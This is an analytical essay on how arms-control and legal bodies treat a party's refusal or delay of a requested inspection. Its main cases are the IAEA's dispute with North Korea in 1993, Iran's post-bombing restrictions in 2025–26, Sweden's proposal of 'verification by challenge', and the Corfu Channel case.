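# Refusal or delay of a requested inspection as evidence of violation

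## Inspection requests, refusals and delays

An inspection agreement gives an outside body the right to enter a site, examine it and report what it finds, so that the other parties don't have to rely on a promise. States have mostly used such agreements to control weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries that have renounced nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work for chemical plants and stockpiles. Most visits attract no attention. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their mid-range ground-launched missiles. The parties carried out 851 inspections under the treaty in 13 years, according to *On-Site Inspections* by Ifft, a former deputy director of the US agency that ran the American side.

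Inspectors who are refused access to a site cannot tell whether the party that controls it has committed a violation, because that party also controls the evidence. Iran is the current example. Just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. A year later, the agency's head could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). He had no grounds to report whether Iran had diverted it to a weapon.

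Evidence gathered from outside a site is a poor substitute for inspection. In February 2026 the agency saw, in commercial satellite images, regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, and it asked to go in. It could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried. Ifft cites Iraq as a warning. Trucks that the US Secretary of State presented to the UN Security Council in 2003 as decontamination vehicles were probably water trucks, and inspectors had already seen them up close. No inspection regime between states yet covers AI, but an agreement to limit AI development would face the same difficulty if it relied on inspection.

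### Who may ask for what

The inspecting body is the agency, council or state entitled to request access and report on the result. What it may request depends on the kind of inspection.

Routine inspections follow a schedule or quota that the parties settle in advance. The IAEA's template for nuclear safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), limits inspectors on these visits to agreed "strategic points" and to the accounting and operating records. They give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent and a week's notice at most others, and may make some visits unannounced. Each larger reactor adds 50 inspector-days to the yearly maximum that a country must accept.

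A special inspection goes beyond these visits. The IAEA may seek one when it considers its information, including the state's explanations, inadequate for its task. The agency and the state must then consult at once, and the agency may obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the question goes to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors or to arbitration. The Board can end this process early by deciding that action is "essential and urgent" and calling on the state to act without delay. Since the template sets no deadline in hours or days, a state can resist a special inspection for some time before anyone can confidently say it has broken a duty.

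A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, made at another party's request. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may request one at any location in another member's territory. The inspected state gets as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the border, and it cannot veto the inspection. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, by a vote of three quarters of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two states concerned takes part in that decision. The inspected state may, however, shield installations and data unrelated to chemical weapons through managed access, a set of arrangements that still lets inspectors answer their question. When Ifft wrote in the mid-2000s,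 no state had yet requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

### Degrees of obstruction

A refusal is the denial of access to a place, record, person or sample that inspectors have asked for under an agreement. If an inspector on a routine nuclear visit asks to see a building outside the strategic points and is denied, that is not a refusal in this sense, because the request goes beyond what the agreement allows.

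The plainest way to block an inspection is to refuse it openly. The classic case is North Korea, which rejected a special inspection in 1993. In July 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. That September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but it declared the agreement terminated in November.

Delay means granting access later than the agreement allows, or so late that the party could have removed the evidence. It is easy to identify when the agreement sets a deadline, but otherwise it takes judgment. "Delay" understates the IAEA's wait to examine the design of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency had planned to do this in June 2025 but called the visit off when the bombing began. In February 2026 it asked Iran to arrange the examination as soon as possible, and offered to do it in an office in Tehran if the site was a problem.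 By September it still did not know the plant's precise location, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

Partial access is harder to interpret. In November 2025 the agency's head told his Board that inspectors had returned to Iran and visited many of the facilities spared by the bombing, but that full inspection had yet to resume (IAEA, 2025). A year later, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Those visits are useful, but they do little to establish where the highly enriched uranium went. Partial access can also be entirely proper, as when a chemical firm covers equipment that is irrelevant to the inspectors'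 question.

A party may also admit inspectors but set conditions on who they are or what they do. The IAEA template allows a state to object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. One objection is an ordinary use of this right, but repeated objections that impede inspections become a matter for the Board. States could also use visas and escorts to obstruct inspectors, so the template requires states to issue visas as quickly as possible and forbids escorts to delay inspectors. Limits on sampling matter at least as much, because a team that may walk through a building but may not take a sample out of it can leave with its main question unanswered.

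Finally, a party may claim that access is unsafe or impossible. Iran wrote to the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The claim had some basis, since the agency itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons in June 2025, and it stopped work again when new attacks began on 28 February 2026. Under the IAEA template, if a state concludes that unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, the state and the agency must promptly work out how the agency can still do its job.

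The dispute is therefore about when the danger ended and which sites it affects. By September the four Western governments acknowledged the safety concerns but said, citing the agency, that no current technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out. Damage to the bombed halls also cannot explain the lack of access to sites that the 2025 strikes did not hit. The agency's June 2026 report listed 13 such facilities, of which it had inspected only those at Bushehr in the preceding months. Iran's argument about continuing threats would apply more widely, since any site can be threatened with attack.

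### Breach, evidence and trigger

A refusal can be an access breach, which is a violation of the duty to admit inspectors, whatever the site contains. The same refusal can also be evidence of an underlying violation, the forbidden activity that the inspection was meant to find. It can also be a trigger, an event to which the agreement attaches a consequence such as a lost vote, a trade restriction or a report to the Security Council. Much of the disagreement over refused inspections comes from treating proof of one as proof of another.

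The Board's resolution of June 2026, published by the IAEA (2026), repeated the agency's judgment that its lack of access to Iran's enriched uranium was "a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance". This phrase combines concern about what may have happened to the material with Iran's duty to show what happened to it. The Board separated these issues more carefully in its resolution of June 2025. It found in one paragraph that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance, and in the next that the agency could not verify that no diversion had taken place.

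In September 2026, 15 months after that finding, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 states in favour, three against and eight abstaining. Introducing the resolution, the UK government (2026) pointed to Iran's denial of access to every nuclear facility in the latest reporting period and argued that more time was unlikely to change its course. But the non-compliance finding behind the referral concerned old uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Al-Monitor (2026) described the standoff over the bombed plants as a separate dispute. The referral was therefore not the prescribed penalty for keeping inspectors out of those plants.

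A hypothetical case shows how a delayed inspection can trigger a penalty even if the country has neither made banned weapons nor breached its duty to admit inspectors. Suppose a treaty bans nerve agents, gives inspectors entry to any chemical plant within 24 hours of a request, and suspends a country's chemical exports if inspectors are still outside after that time, for any reason. The treaty excuses a delay if an accident makes entry dangerous. Inspectors ask to see a pesticide plant.

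Suppose the plant makes only pesticide, and its owner keeps inspectors out for three days to protect a valuable recipe. The state has breached its duty to provide access and exports stop, but there is no underlying violation. If honest firms with valuable recipes often refuse entry for this reason, the refusal is weak evidence of an underlying violation.

Now suppose the plant makes nerve agent. The staff spend 20 hours flushing the pipes, then open the gate four hours before the deadline. The state has met its duty of access and faces no penalty, though the violation is real and the staff have flushed away the best evidence of it. A cautious inspector would still record the 20-hour delay.

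Suppose a chlorine leak closes the site for a week. The treaty excuses the state, so it is not in breach. Anyone can confirm the accident from the road, so the closure is little evidence of nerve agent. Exports still stop, because the drafters tied the penalty to the absence of inspectors, not to fault.

Under real treaties, someone other than the inspectors resolves this question. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of data, from verification, a political judgment about whether a party is keeping its obligation. A team in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the team's final report must include its factual findings and an assessment of the access and cooperation it received. The Executive Council then considers whether any non-compliance has occurred. The council can therefore consider obstruction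 as a separate fact, even when the team found nothing else.

Access breaches also vary in seriousness. Ifft distinguishes technical or unintended violations, such as missed deadlines, from violations that matter mainly because politicians and the press take them up, and from violations of real military significance. A rule that treats a visa that arrives two days late the same as a locked enrichment hall will be too harsh on the first or too lenient on the second.

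### Who has to prove what

If inspectors cannot get in and the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. In a criminal trial, that party is the prosecution. An inspection agreement can leave the burden with the accuser, place it on the inspected party, or shift it when a certain event occurs, and a refused inspection is an obvious choice for that event.

A presumption of noncompliance is a rule that treats a party that refuses inspection as in violation until it shows otherwise. An adverse inference is a conclusion, drawn in a particular case, that the withheld evidence would have hurt the party withholding it. Suppose a state refuses an inspection of a lawful pesticide plant to protect a secret recipe. Under a presumption, the state would have to clear its name, and letting inspectors in might be enough to do it. A council free to draw an adverse inference would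 consider how well the recipe explanation held up and whether the owner had offered to cover the sensitive equipment, and it might decide to infer nothing.

The IAEA template goes part of the way without using either device. The Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It need not find that the state diverted material. Before acting, the Board must take account of the assurance that inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration. An unanswered question therefore counts against the state, although the finding does not settle whether it diverted material. The IAEA used nearly the same words in its November 2026 report, which said that a lack of cooperation left it "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted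 none of its declared material, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

There is a limit to the burden that can fairly be placed on a state. Ifft points out that inspections can prove that something existed, but never that something does not exist. He quotes Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq: "you cannot say that, simply because something is unaccounted for, it exists." No state could show that its whole territory is free of a forbidden activity. But a state can normally open one named building, so it is much easier to defend putting the burden on the state in that case.

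### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main views of what should follow when a party turns inspectors away or keeps them waiting:

- Refusal counts as noncompliance, and the refusing party stands in violation unless it shows otherwise.
- Refusal is evidence, to weigh along with everything else the inspecting body knows.
- Refusal can be justified, since a party may have unrelated secrets to protect, a real danger on the site or an abusive request to resist.
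- Refusal carries a fixed penalty whatever it hides, with no new vote and no finding of guilt.

The views partly overlap. Someone can favor stopping the pesticide maker's exports on the second day without believing or saying that it makes nerve agent.

The choice among them depends largely on how often refusals have hidden violations. If violators refuse far more often than compliant parties do, refusal is strong evidence of a violation, and presuming one will rarely wrong anyone. But compliant parties may refuse nearly as often, out of pride, secrecy or fear of attack, in which case the presumption will regularly lead to false findings against them.

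Penalties for refusal may not always persuade a party to admit inspectors. A party that expects to lose more by refusing inspectors than by admitting them has reason to admit them, but one hiding a serious violation may prefer the penalty to being found out, and one that feels it has no good option may leave the agreement.

Somebody then has to impose the penalty. In 2003 the IAEA Board reported to the Security Council and the General Assembly that North Korea was not in compliance and that the agency could not verify that the country had diverted no nuclear material. About two years later, Ifft wrote that neither body had taken any action.

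## The view that refusal should count as noncompliance

A refusal can count as noncompliance in a narrow or a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it breaches the duty to give inspectors access. In the broad sense, it also creates a presumption that the site hides an underlying violation. Few people would dispute the narrow view where the duty to admit inspectors is clear. The broad view needs more justification because an innocent party could be presumed to have committed a violation. The IAEA's dispute with North Korea in 1992 and 1993 involved both views.

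### The argument for a presumption

The argument starts from consent. A state that joins an inspection agreement accepts inspection in exchange for the other parties' trust or restraint. In its safeguards agreement of January 1992, North Korea promised to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material and, under Article 3, to cooperate with the IAEA in applying them. A state that has made such a promise has less ground to complain when others draw a conclusion from its refusal. Because the argument depends on the promise, it does not support presuming anything about a state that turns away inspectors who had no right to enter.

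The refusing party also controls the evidence. If the inspecting body had to prove a violation first, it would need what is inside the site, and the party could win every dispute by refusing entry. The party can often end the doubt quickly by allowing a visit. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, gave an example in a Security Council briefing published by the agency (1993). In September 1992, North Korea let IAEA officials visit a site they suspected of holding nuclear waste. They concluded that it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the agency lost interest in it.

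A presumption of noncompliance is also meant to make refusal as damaging as discovery, so that violators gain nothing by refusing inspection. Suppose inspectors ask to see 100 sites, ten of which hide banned work, and refusal brings only suspicion. The ten violators will prefer suspicion to proof and refuse. The inspectors can then visit the other 90 sites and find no violations. In a related argument to the Council, Blix said that safeguards had to be good enough to uncover breaches with high probability, and that when a state resisted the agency's rights, the agency needed the Council's backing.

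### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, including about 100 grams of plutonium. Albright (1994) points out in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that this is too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, at a plant in Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

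Separating plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste. The mix of isotopes in both the plutonium and the waste depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. IAEA inspectors sampled both, and from July 1992 the results began to conflict with North Korea's declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which set out the case for the Security Council. The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste that the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested that the plutonium had been separated in several operations, not one.

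Blix compared the samples to two gloves that don't match, which meant that two more gloves should exist somewhere. He could not say how much plutonium was missing, because the analysis could not show whether it was grams or kilograms. He also told the Council that errors in a state's first declaration are common and that closer investigation normally resolves them. In this case, months of questions resolved some minor discrepancies but not the major ones.

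The agency looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but by Blix's figures each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from another government showed two possible waste sites at Yongbyon. One was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. IAEA officials had visited it on 14 September 1992 and seen some military equipment inside, and their hosts had described it as a one-storey building. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, since hidden by landscaping, with a layout that suggested waste disposal. The other site looked like an open-air waste store. Satellite pictures from the autumn of 1992 showed it being covered with earth, its access road disappearing, and trees and shrubs being planted.

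### From request to deadline

Blix first asked for an informal visit, because the agency had never carried out a special inspection of an undeclared site and he thought an informal visit would be easier for North Korea to accept. The North Korean minister of atomic energy had earlier invited IAEA officials to see sites whether or not they were in the declaration, and Blix relied on that invitation when the two met in Vienna at the end of November. The minister's side replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but did not decline the visit. A senior IAEA mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 made no further progress, and neither did an inspection team that spent nearly two weeks there.

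On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites under Articles 73 and 77 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, which cover special inspections. North Korea offered more talks. Its minister came to Vienna on 20 February with some useful data on the reactor but did not offer access to either site.

North Korea's compliance with its agreement up to then was open to dispute, because Article 77 makes the extra access depend on the state's consent. Blix argued that the duty to cooperate in Article 3 already covered access to places that the agency had reason to link to nuclear waste. The Board of Governors ended the argument by using Article 18, which lets it demand urgent action. It met in closed session, saw the satellite pictures and heard a detailed account of the discrepancies. On 25 February it decided, without a vote, that access was essential and urgent,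 and told Blix to report back within a month.

Blix proposed sending a team that would reach Pyongyang on 16 March. On 10 March North Korea put off its answer, citing Team Spirit, a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and a "state of semi-war" that its supreme commander had declared. Two days later it announced it was leaving the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months, so the safeguards agreement still bound it. On 16 March it wrote that it could not receive the agency's inspection teams at all, which extended the refusal from the two disputed places to ordinary inspections.

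On 19 March Blix warned that without access he would have to report noncompliance at the Board's next meeting. The minister replied on 30 March that he was ready to consult about the agreement but that the special inspection was not a matter for discussion. The Board acted on 1 April, 51 days after the formal request.

This sequence makes it hard to argue that the Board punished a misunderstanding, because North Korea had by then rejected a formal request, a Board decision and an explicit warning. The case also supports a more cautious rule than treating a single refusal as a violation, since the Board declared North Korea noncompliant only after it had examined the grounds for the request and endorsed it. This caution took time, and the suspected waste store was already covered with earth before the agency made its formal request.

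### Two separate findings

The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993) found North Korea in "non-compliance with its obligations" under the safeguards agreement. The Board based this finding on Blix's report, which listed Article 3 (the general duty to cooperate), Articles 18, 73 and 77 (urgent action and special inspections), and Article 71 (the agency's right to check a state's first declaration through ad hoc inspections). All of these provisions concern cooperation and access, so the Board could find that North Korea had breached them without knowing what lay under the building in Yongbyon.

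The Board also found, under Article 19, that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. To prove diversion, the agency would have had to trace plutonium from the reactor to a weapons program, using records and samples that North Korea controlled. Under Article 19, it only had to show what it needed to rule out diversion and that it did not have it. The mismatch between North Korea's plutonium and waste, together with the closed sites, was enough to show this.

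An Article 19 finding does not require any refusal. North Korea told the agency that all operating records of a pilot fuel plant had been destroyed in 1991, before the agreement took effect, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), a history of the case. Missing records could leave the agency unable to verify a declaration even if the state allowed every inspection. The drafters allowed for this by making the consequences different. Under the agency's statute the Board "shall" report noncompliance to the Security Council, while under Article 19 it "may" report that the agency cannot verify. The Board used both provisions in North Korea's case.

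So the Board fully adopted the narrow version of the view and only part of the broad one. It declared the refusal a breach. On the question of weapons, it made North Korea bear the consequences of the doubt but did not presume that North Korea had diverted anything. Blix took the same position in November 1993, when he told the UN General Assembly that the agency "has not asserted" that North Korea was diverting nuclear material for weapons development, as the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Still Suspected of Making Nuclear Arms* reported. He added that the agency could not prove that North Korea wasn't doing so, mainly because it would not cooperate. At a news conference he went somewhat further and acknowledged that the waste samples had raised a suspicion of weapons work.

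The IAEA's suspicion of North Korea came from samples. Blix had told the Security Council that the agency's findings pointed to undeclared plutonium, and those laboratory results did not depend on North Korea's refusal of inspections. The refusal kept the agency from testing its suspicion, and the apparent concealment made an innocent explanation less likely. But because the physical evidence came first, this case doesn't show how much weight a refusal deserves when it is the only sign of a violation, which is when a presumption of noncompliance would matter most.

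### North Korea's objections

North Korea objected mainly that the two sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. Blix answered that a military label could not exempt a site when the agency had reason to think it relevant, and that both sites lay inside a nuclear research centre. Otherwise a state could shield any building by moving military equipment into it. He said the agency had no interest in the military contents and offered to discuss ways to protect them, as long as inspectors could take samples. This was an early offer of what the Chemical Weapons Convention calls managed access. North Korea did not take up the offer, which weakens the claim that secrecy was the real obstacle, though it may have feared that any concession would lead to more demands. In its withdrawal statement, the government accused the United States of planning to demand "one military site today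 and another tomorrow".

North Korea also objected to the use of another state's intelligence. It said that the United States, with which it was still formally in conflict, had fabricated the information, and that accepting the inspection would have legitimized American espionage. The agency replied that its doubts came from its own samples and North Korea's own data, and that it therefore could not ignore what it knew about the two sites. This was a sound account of why the agency was suspicious but a less complete one of where it wanted to look, since the choice of sites did depend on pictures from outside the agency. If someone had doctored the pictures, a visit would have exposed the fraud, but it would also have shown an adversary's ally the inside of a military building. A state that fears this can refuse an inspection without having a violation to hide.

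A third complaint was bias. North Korea said that the agency had joined an American plot, ignored demands to inspect US nuclear weapons and bases in South Korea, and tolerated moves by Japan and South Korea toward nuclear arms. Blix called the charge unfair and noted that the Board had endorsed his staff's conduct, again without a vote. That endorsement shows broad support on the Board, but it would not persuade a government that believed the Board was following Washington's lead. North Korea also predicted the outcome, declaring on 12 March that the United States planned to have it charged with failing to carry out the special inspection and then to seek Security Council sanctions. Any presumption that refusal means noncompliance invites this complaint, because an opponent who can get a request approved can also provoke the refusal that puts the other side in the wrong.

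The minister pleaded "semi-war", and Blix wrote on the same day that this could not impede the agreement. The plea was weaker than the one Iran has made about its bombed plants since June 2025, because the military exercise was a show of force and not an attack.

### What followed the finding

The Security Council took up the matter on 11 May 1993. In Resolution 825 it called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, asked Blix to keep consulting and urged other states to encourage a positive response, but it imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour and none against, with China and Pakistan abstaining (UN Security Council, 1993).

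North Korea called the resolution an interference in its internal affairs and an obstacle to talks with the agency. Some access returned when an IAEA team serviced cameras and other equipment at Yongbyon between 10 and 14 May. On 11 June, a day before its withdrawal from the NPT was due to take effect, North Korea announced in a joint statement with the United States that it was suspending the withdrawal. Direct talks with Washington therefore probably had at least as much to do with the decision as the Board's finding.

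Blix reported in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) that North Korea still allowed only partial access in August 1993, issuing visas late and letting the next team do only part of its work. When the two sides met in Pyongyang in September, North Korea wanted to talk mainly about the agency's "injustice". By November Blix believed that the cameras had run out of film and power. North Korea then offered to admit inspectors to service the equipment, but Blix refused to accept this as a substitute for the full set of inspections. The General Assembly voted 140 to one to urge North Korea to cooperate immediately.

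North Korea took its most damaging step on 7 May 1994, when it began unloading the used fuel from its reactor without letting the agency carry out checks that would have revealed the history of the core. Those checks offered a way to test the 1992 declaration without entering the two disputed sites. On 30 May the Security Council urged North Korea to unload the fuel in the way the agency required. North Korea carried on and finished on 21 June, spoiling this evidence while the dispute over access to the sites continued.

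The first material penalty in the IAEA's chronology came on 10 June 1994, more than 14 months after the finding of noncompliance, when the Board suspended the agency's non-medical aid to North Korea. North Korea left the IAEA three days later, although the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement remained in force.

The crisis ended with the Agreed Framework, signed with the United States in October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program. Alvarez (2020), who worked on securing the used fuel, recalls that North Korea was to receive fuel oil, economic cooperation and two modern nuclear power plants in exchange. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously until December 2002 and confirmed that no used fuel went through the Radiochemical Laboratory in that time. North Korea still refused to let them take samples at the frozen plants.

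The bargain produced years of monitoring, which the finding of noncompliance had not done, but it left the original question unanswered. The bargain collapsed at the end of 2002, when North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and sent the inspectors home. In January 2003 Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that North Korea had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993. In the same speech, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, January 6* (2003), he warned of a "dangerous precedent" that noncompliance "can be tolerated".

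ElBaradei's warning points to a weakness in the argument from incentives, which holds only if a violator fears the label of noncompliance about as much as it fears discovery. North Korea carried that label for almost ten years, during which it lost some technical aid but was promised two reactors. A presumption of noncompliance determines who is at fault, but it does not determine the consequences unless the parties have also agreed on a penalty in advance.

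### The undeclared plutonium

North Korea's first declaration was almost certainly false. The IAEA's history of 2011 repeated the conclusion that North Korea had recovered more plutonium than it declared. US intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea had secretly removed fuel from its reactor during a 70-day shutdown in 1989. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*, the State Department put the plutonium yield at about 6 to 8 kilograms. That is at least 60 times the declared amount. A later paper, the Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean plutonium stock mid 2005*, gives 8 to 9 kilograms as a worst case and says such estimates remain controversial.

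North Korea came closest to settling the matter in 2008, when it gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, as the Arms Control Association reported. The American side expected these to cover "all three reprocessing campaigns", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Update on the Six Party Talks*. The declared campaign of 1990 and two later ones, in 2003 and 2005, already make three, so the phrase is probably not an admission that there was more than one campaign before 1992.

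A physical test was also available. The reactor's graphite blocks had never been replaced, so they should have kept a record of its output. Albright, quoted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, praised an October 2008 deal because it would have allowed a study of the graphite. But the two governments had not resolved their dispute over inspectors' right to take samples when the Bush administration left office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2009). North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009. Two years later, the IAEA still listed the 1992 discrepancies as unresolved.

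The Board was right to doubt North Korea's declaration in 1993, but the country's later weapons do not prove that it had already diverted plutonium when it refused the special inspection. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford specialist on its nuclear program, put its arsenal at 20 to 60 weapons, most likely 45, in 38 North's *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021). But North Korea said it had reprocessed 8,000 used fuel rods in 2003, after the inspectors left, and turned that plutonium to military use. The 2006 test could have used this newer plutonium.

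## The view that refusal is evidence to be weighed

Refusing an inspection is suspicious because the refusing party usually knows what the inspectors would find, and a state that expects them to expose a violation has a strong reason to keep them out. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares such a state to a bank robber, who does not invite the police to watch. But the chapter also accepts that a state may refuse to protect lawful secrets or to resist harassment.

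People who favor weighing refusals accept both points. They want the inspecting body to consider a party's stated reasons, and everything else the body knows, before drawing an adverse inference. On this view, North Korea's refusal in 1993 deserved considerable weight because laboratory results had already contradicted its declaration. The same refusal would have deserved less weight from a state whose samples matched its declaration.

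Weighing a refusal as evidence also gives some protection against requests made only to provoke one. SIPRI's chapter warns that a state could use such a request to leave a treaty and blame the other side. This tactic is less useful when the inspecting body first asks whether the request had good grounds.

### Verification by challenge

Sweden proposed a system of this kind in the 1960s, when talks on banning nuclear tests had stalled over inspection. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States and Britain asked for 20 visits a year in 1961, and the United States lowered its demand to 12 in August 1962, according to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The Soviet Union feared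 that the monitoring would be a cover for spying. The partial test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests, and in 1966 NZPA-Reuter's *Swedish Disarmament Bid* reported that the Soviet Union still refused to allow foreign inspectors on its soil.

Sweden called its proposal "verification by challenge". If a tremor looked like a nuclear test, other parties could ask the state where it occurred for an explanation. The state could clear itself by inviting inspectors, but it had no duty to do so. A refusal would add to the suspicion the tremor had already raised. Despite the similar name, this was much weaker than a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the inspected state cannot veto. The Soviet Union could still decide who entered the country, and if it let nobody in, the United States could count that as some evidence of a test.

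The idea depended on good seismology, since a refusal means little if the tremor was probably an earthquake. Sweden had calculated that its method would mistake an earthquake for an explosion only once in 15 years. A Swedish delegate defended this figure in July 1967, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifteenth Meeting* (1967). He said the purpose of control was to deter violations, not to supply intelligence, and that a "deterrence level" of 10 percent was sufficient. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, later took up the same question at the committee's successor, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. She thought a 50 percent chance of detection might require more monitoring than states would accept, and that 30 or even 10 percent might be enough to deter cheating.

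In April 1969 Sweden submitted a working paper suggesting provisions for a ban on underground tests. At the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, welcomed the paper as thought-provoking. But states never adopted Sweden's text, so nobody learned whether a suspected government would have invited inspectors.

How much a refusal reveals also depends on what the inspection could have found. SIPRI's chapter estimated that a single hole drilled to look for a small underground test would have at best a 1 in 250 chance of finding evidence. A violator could therefore have admitted a small drilling team at little risk, so refusing one would have been weak evidence of a test. The exception was a test that had leaked radioactive gas to the surface. In that case, according to the chapter, the host country would detect the leak first and then find some way to delay or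 refuse the visit.

### Inference where one state controls the territory

International courts have also had to decide how to treat evidence that one side controls. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and people on board died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines there. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. The court had to decide how much Albania had known about a minefield just off its coast (ICJ 1949).

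Britain argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court refused to presume this, holding that a state's control of its territory does not by itself make the state responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court added that other states may ask the territorial state for an explanation, and that the territorial state cannot avoid giving one by pleading ignorance.

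The evidence against Albania was strong. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire in the direction of British cruisers in May 1946. The nearest mine was about 500 metres from the shore, and the Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in waters overlooked by Albanian lookout posts. After the minesweeping, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying and held it responsible for giving no warning.

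Britain also claimed that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and it relied on a witness who said he had seen crews loading mines in a Yugoslav port. The Court found the evidence insufficient because this graver charge required more certainty.

Some lawyers thought even the finding about Albania's knowledge went too far. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* questions whether indirect evidence could establish a state's responsibility, especially in a case that touched its honour. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, argues that the Court had in practice shifted the burden of proof. This criticism has some merit, since Albania lost largely because it gave no convincing explanation. But Britain first had to prove the facts that called for an explanation, which it would not have had to do under a presumption.

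Britain had also tried to get evidence itself by sweeping the minefield against Albania's clear wishes. It told the Court that it had needed to secure the mines before someone removed them. The Court rejected this defence because a right to enter another state in search of evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states. If inspectors are also barred from forcing their way in, an adverse inference is one of the few ways they can respond to a refusal.

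### The orders that Britain withheld

Albania made its own claim that the British warships had violated its sovereignty by coming to intimidate it. One ship's report on the voyage mentioned orders known as XCU. The Court asked for the orders, but Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. Under Article 49 of its Statute, the Court may call for any document and takes formal note of a refusal, but the article does not specify what the Court should conclude from one.

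The Court drew no adverse inference. It had good evidence that the ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position and had not opened fire, even after two of them struck mines. The British representative had also told the Court that the orders dealt only with what to do if someone fired from the shore.

Britain's secrecy plea was misleading. *The Corfu Channel Case* (Carty, 2004) reproduces the orders and traces the government's internal debate about them. The attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, at first wanted to hand them over, partly because he thought a refusal might look worse than the orders. By 29 October 1948 he had decided that disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages, and he wrote of the "disagreeable necessity of suppressing evidence". The Admiralty argued that it was safer to let the Court judge Britain by what its ships had done on the day, and the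 prime minister agreed. Carty concludes that the officials feared losing the case and were not concerned about security.

If the Court had inferred that the orders would have hurt Britain's case, it would therefore have agreed with Britain's own lawyers. The inference might not have changed the result, because the Court accepted that the navy could sail through the channel to test Albania's reaction. Carty thinks the deception was probably unnecessary. Even so, the Court did not test the secrecy plea, and Britain got away with a false excuse after correctly guessing how the judges would reason.

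### Governments that will not answer

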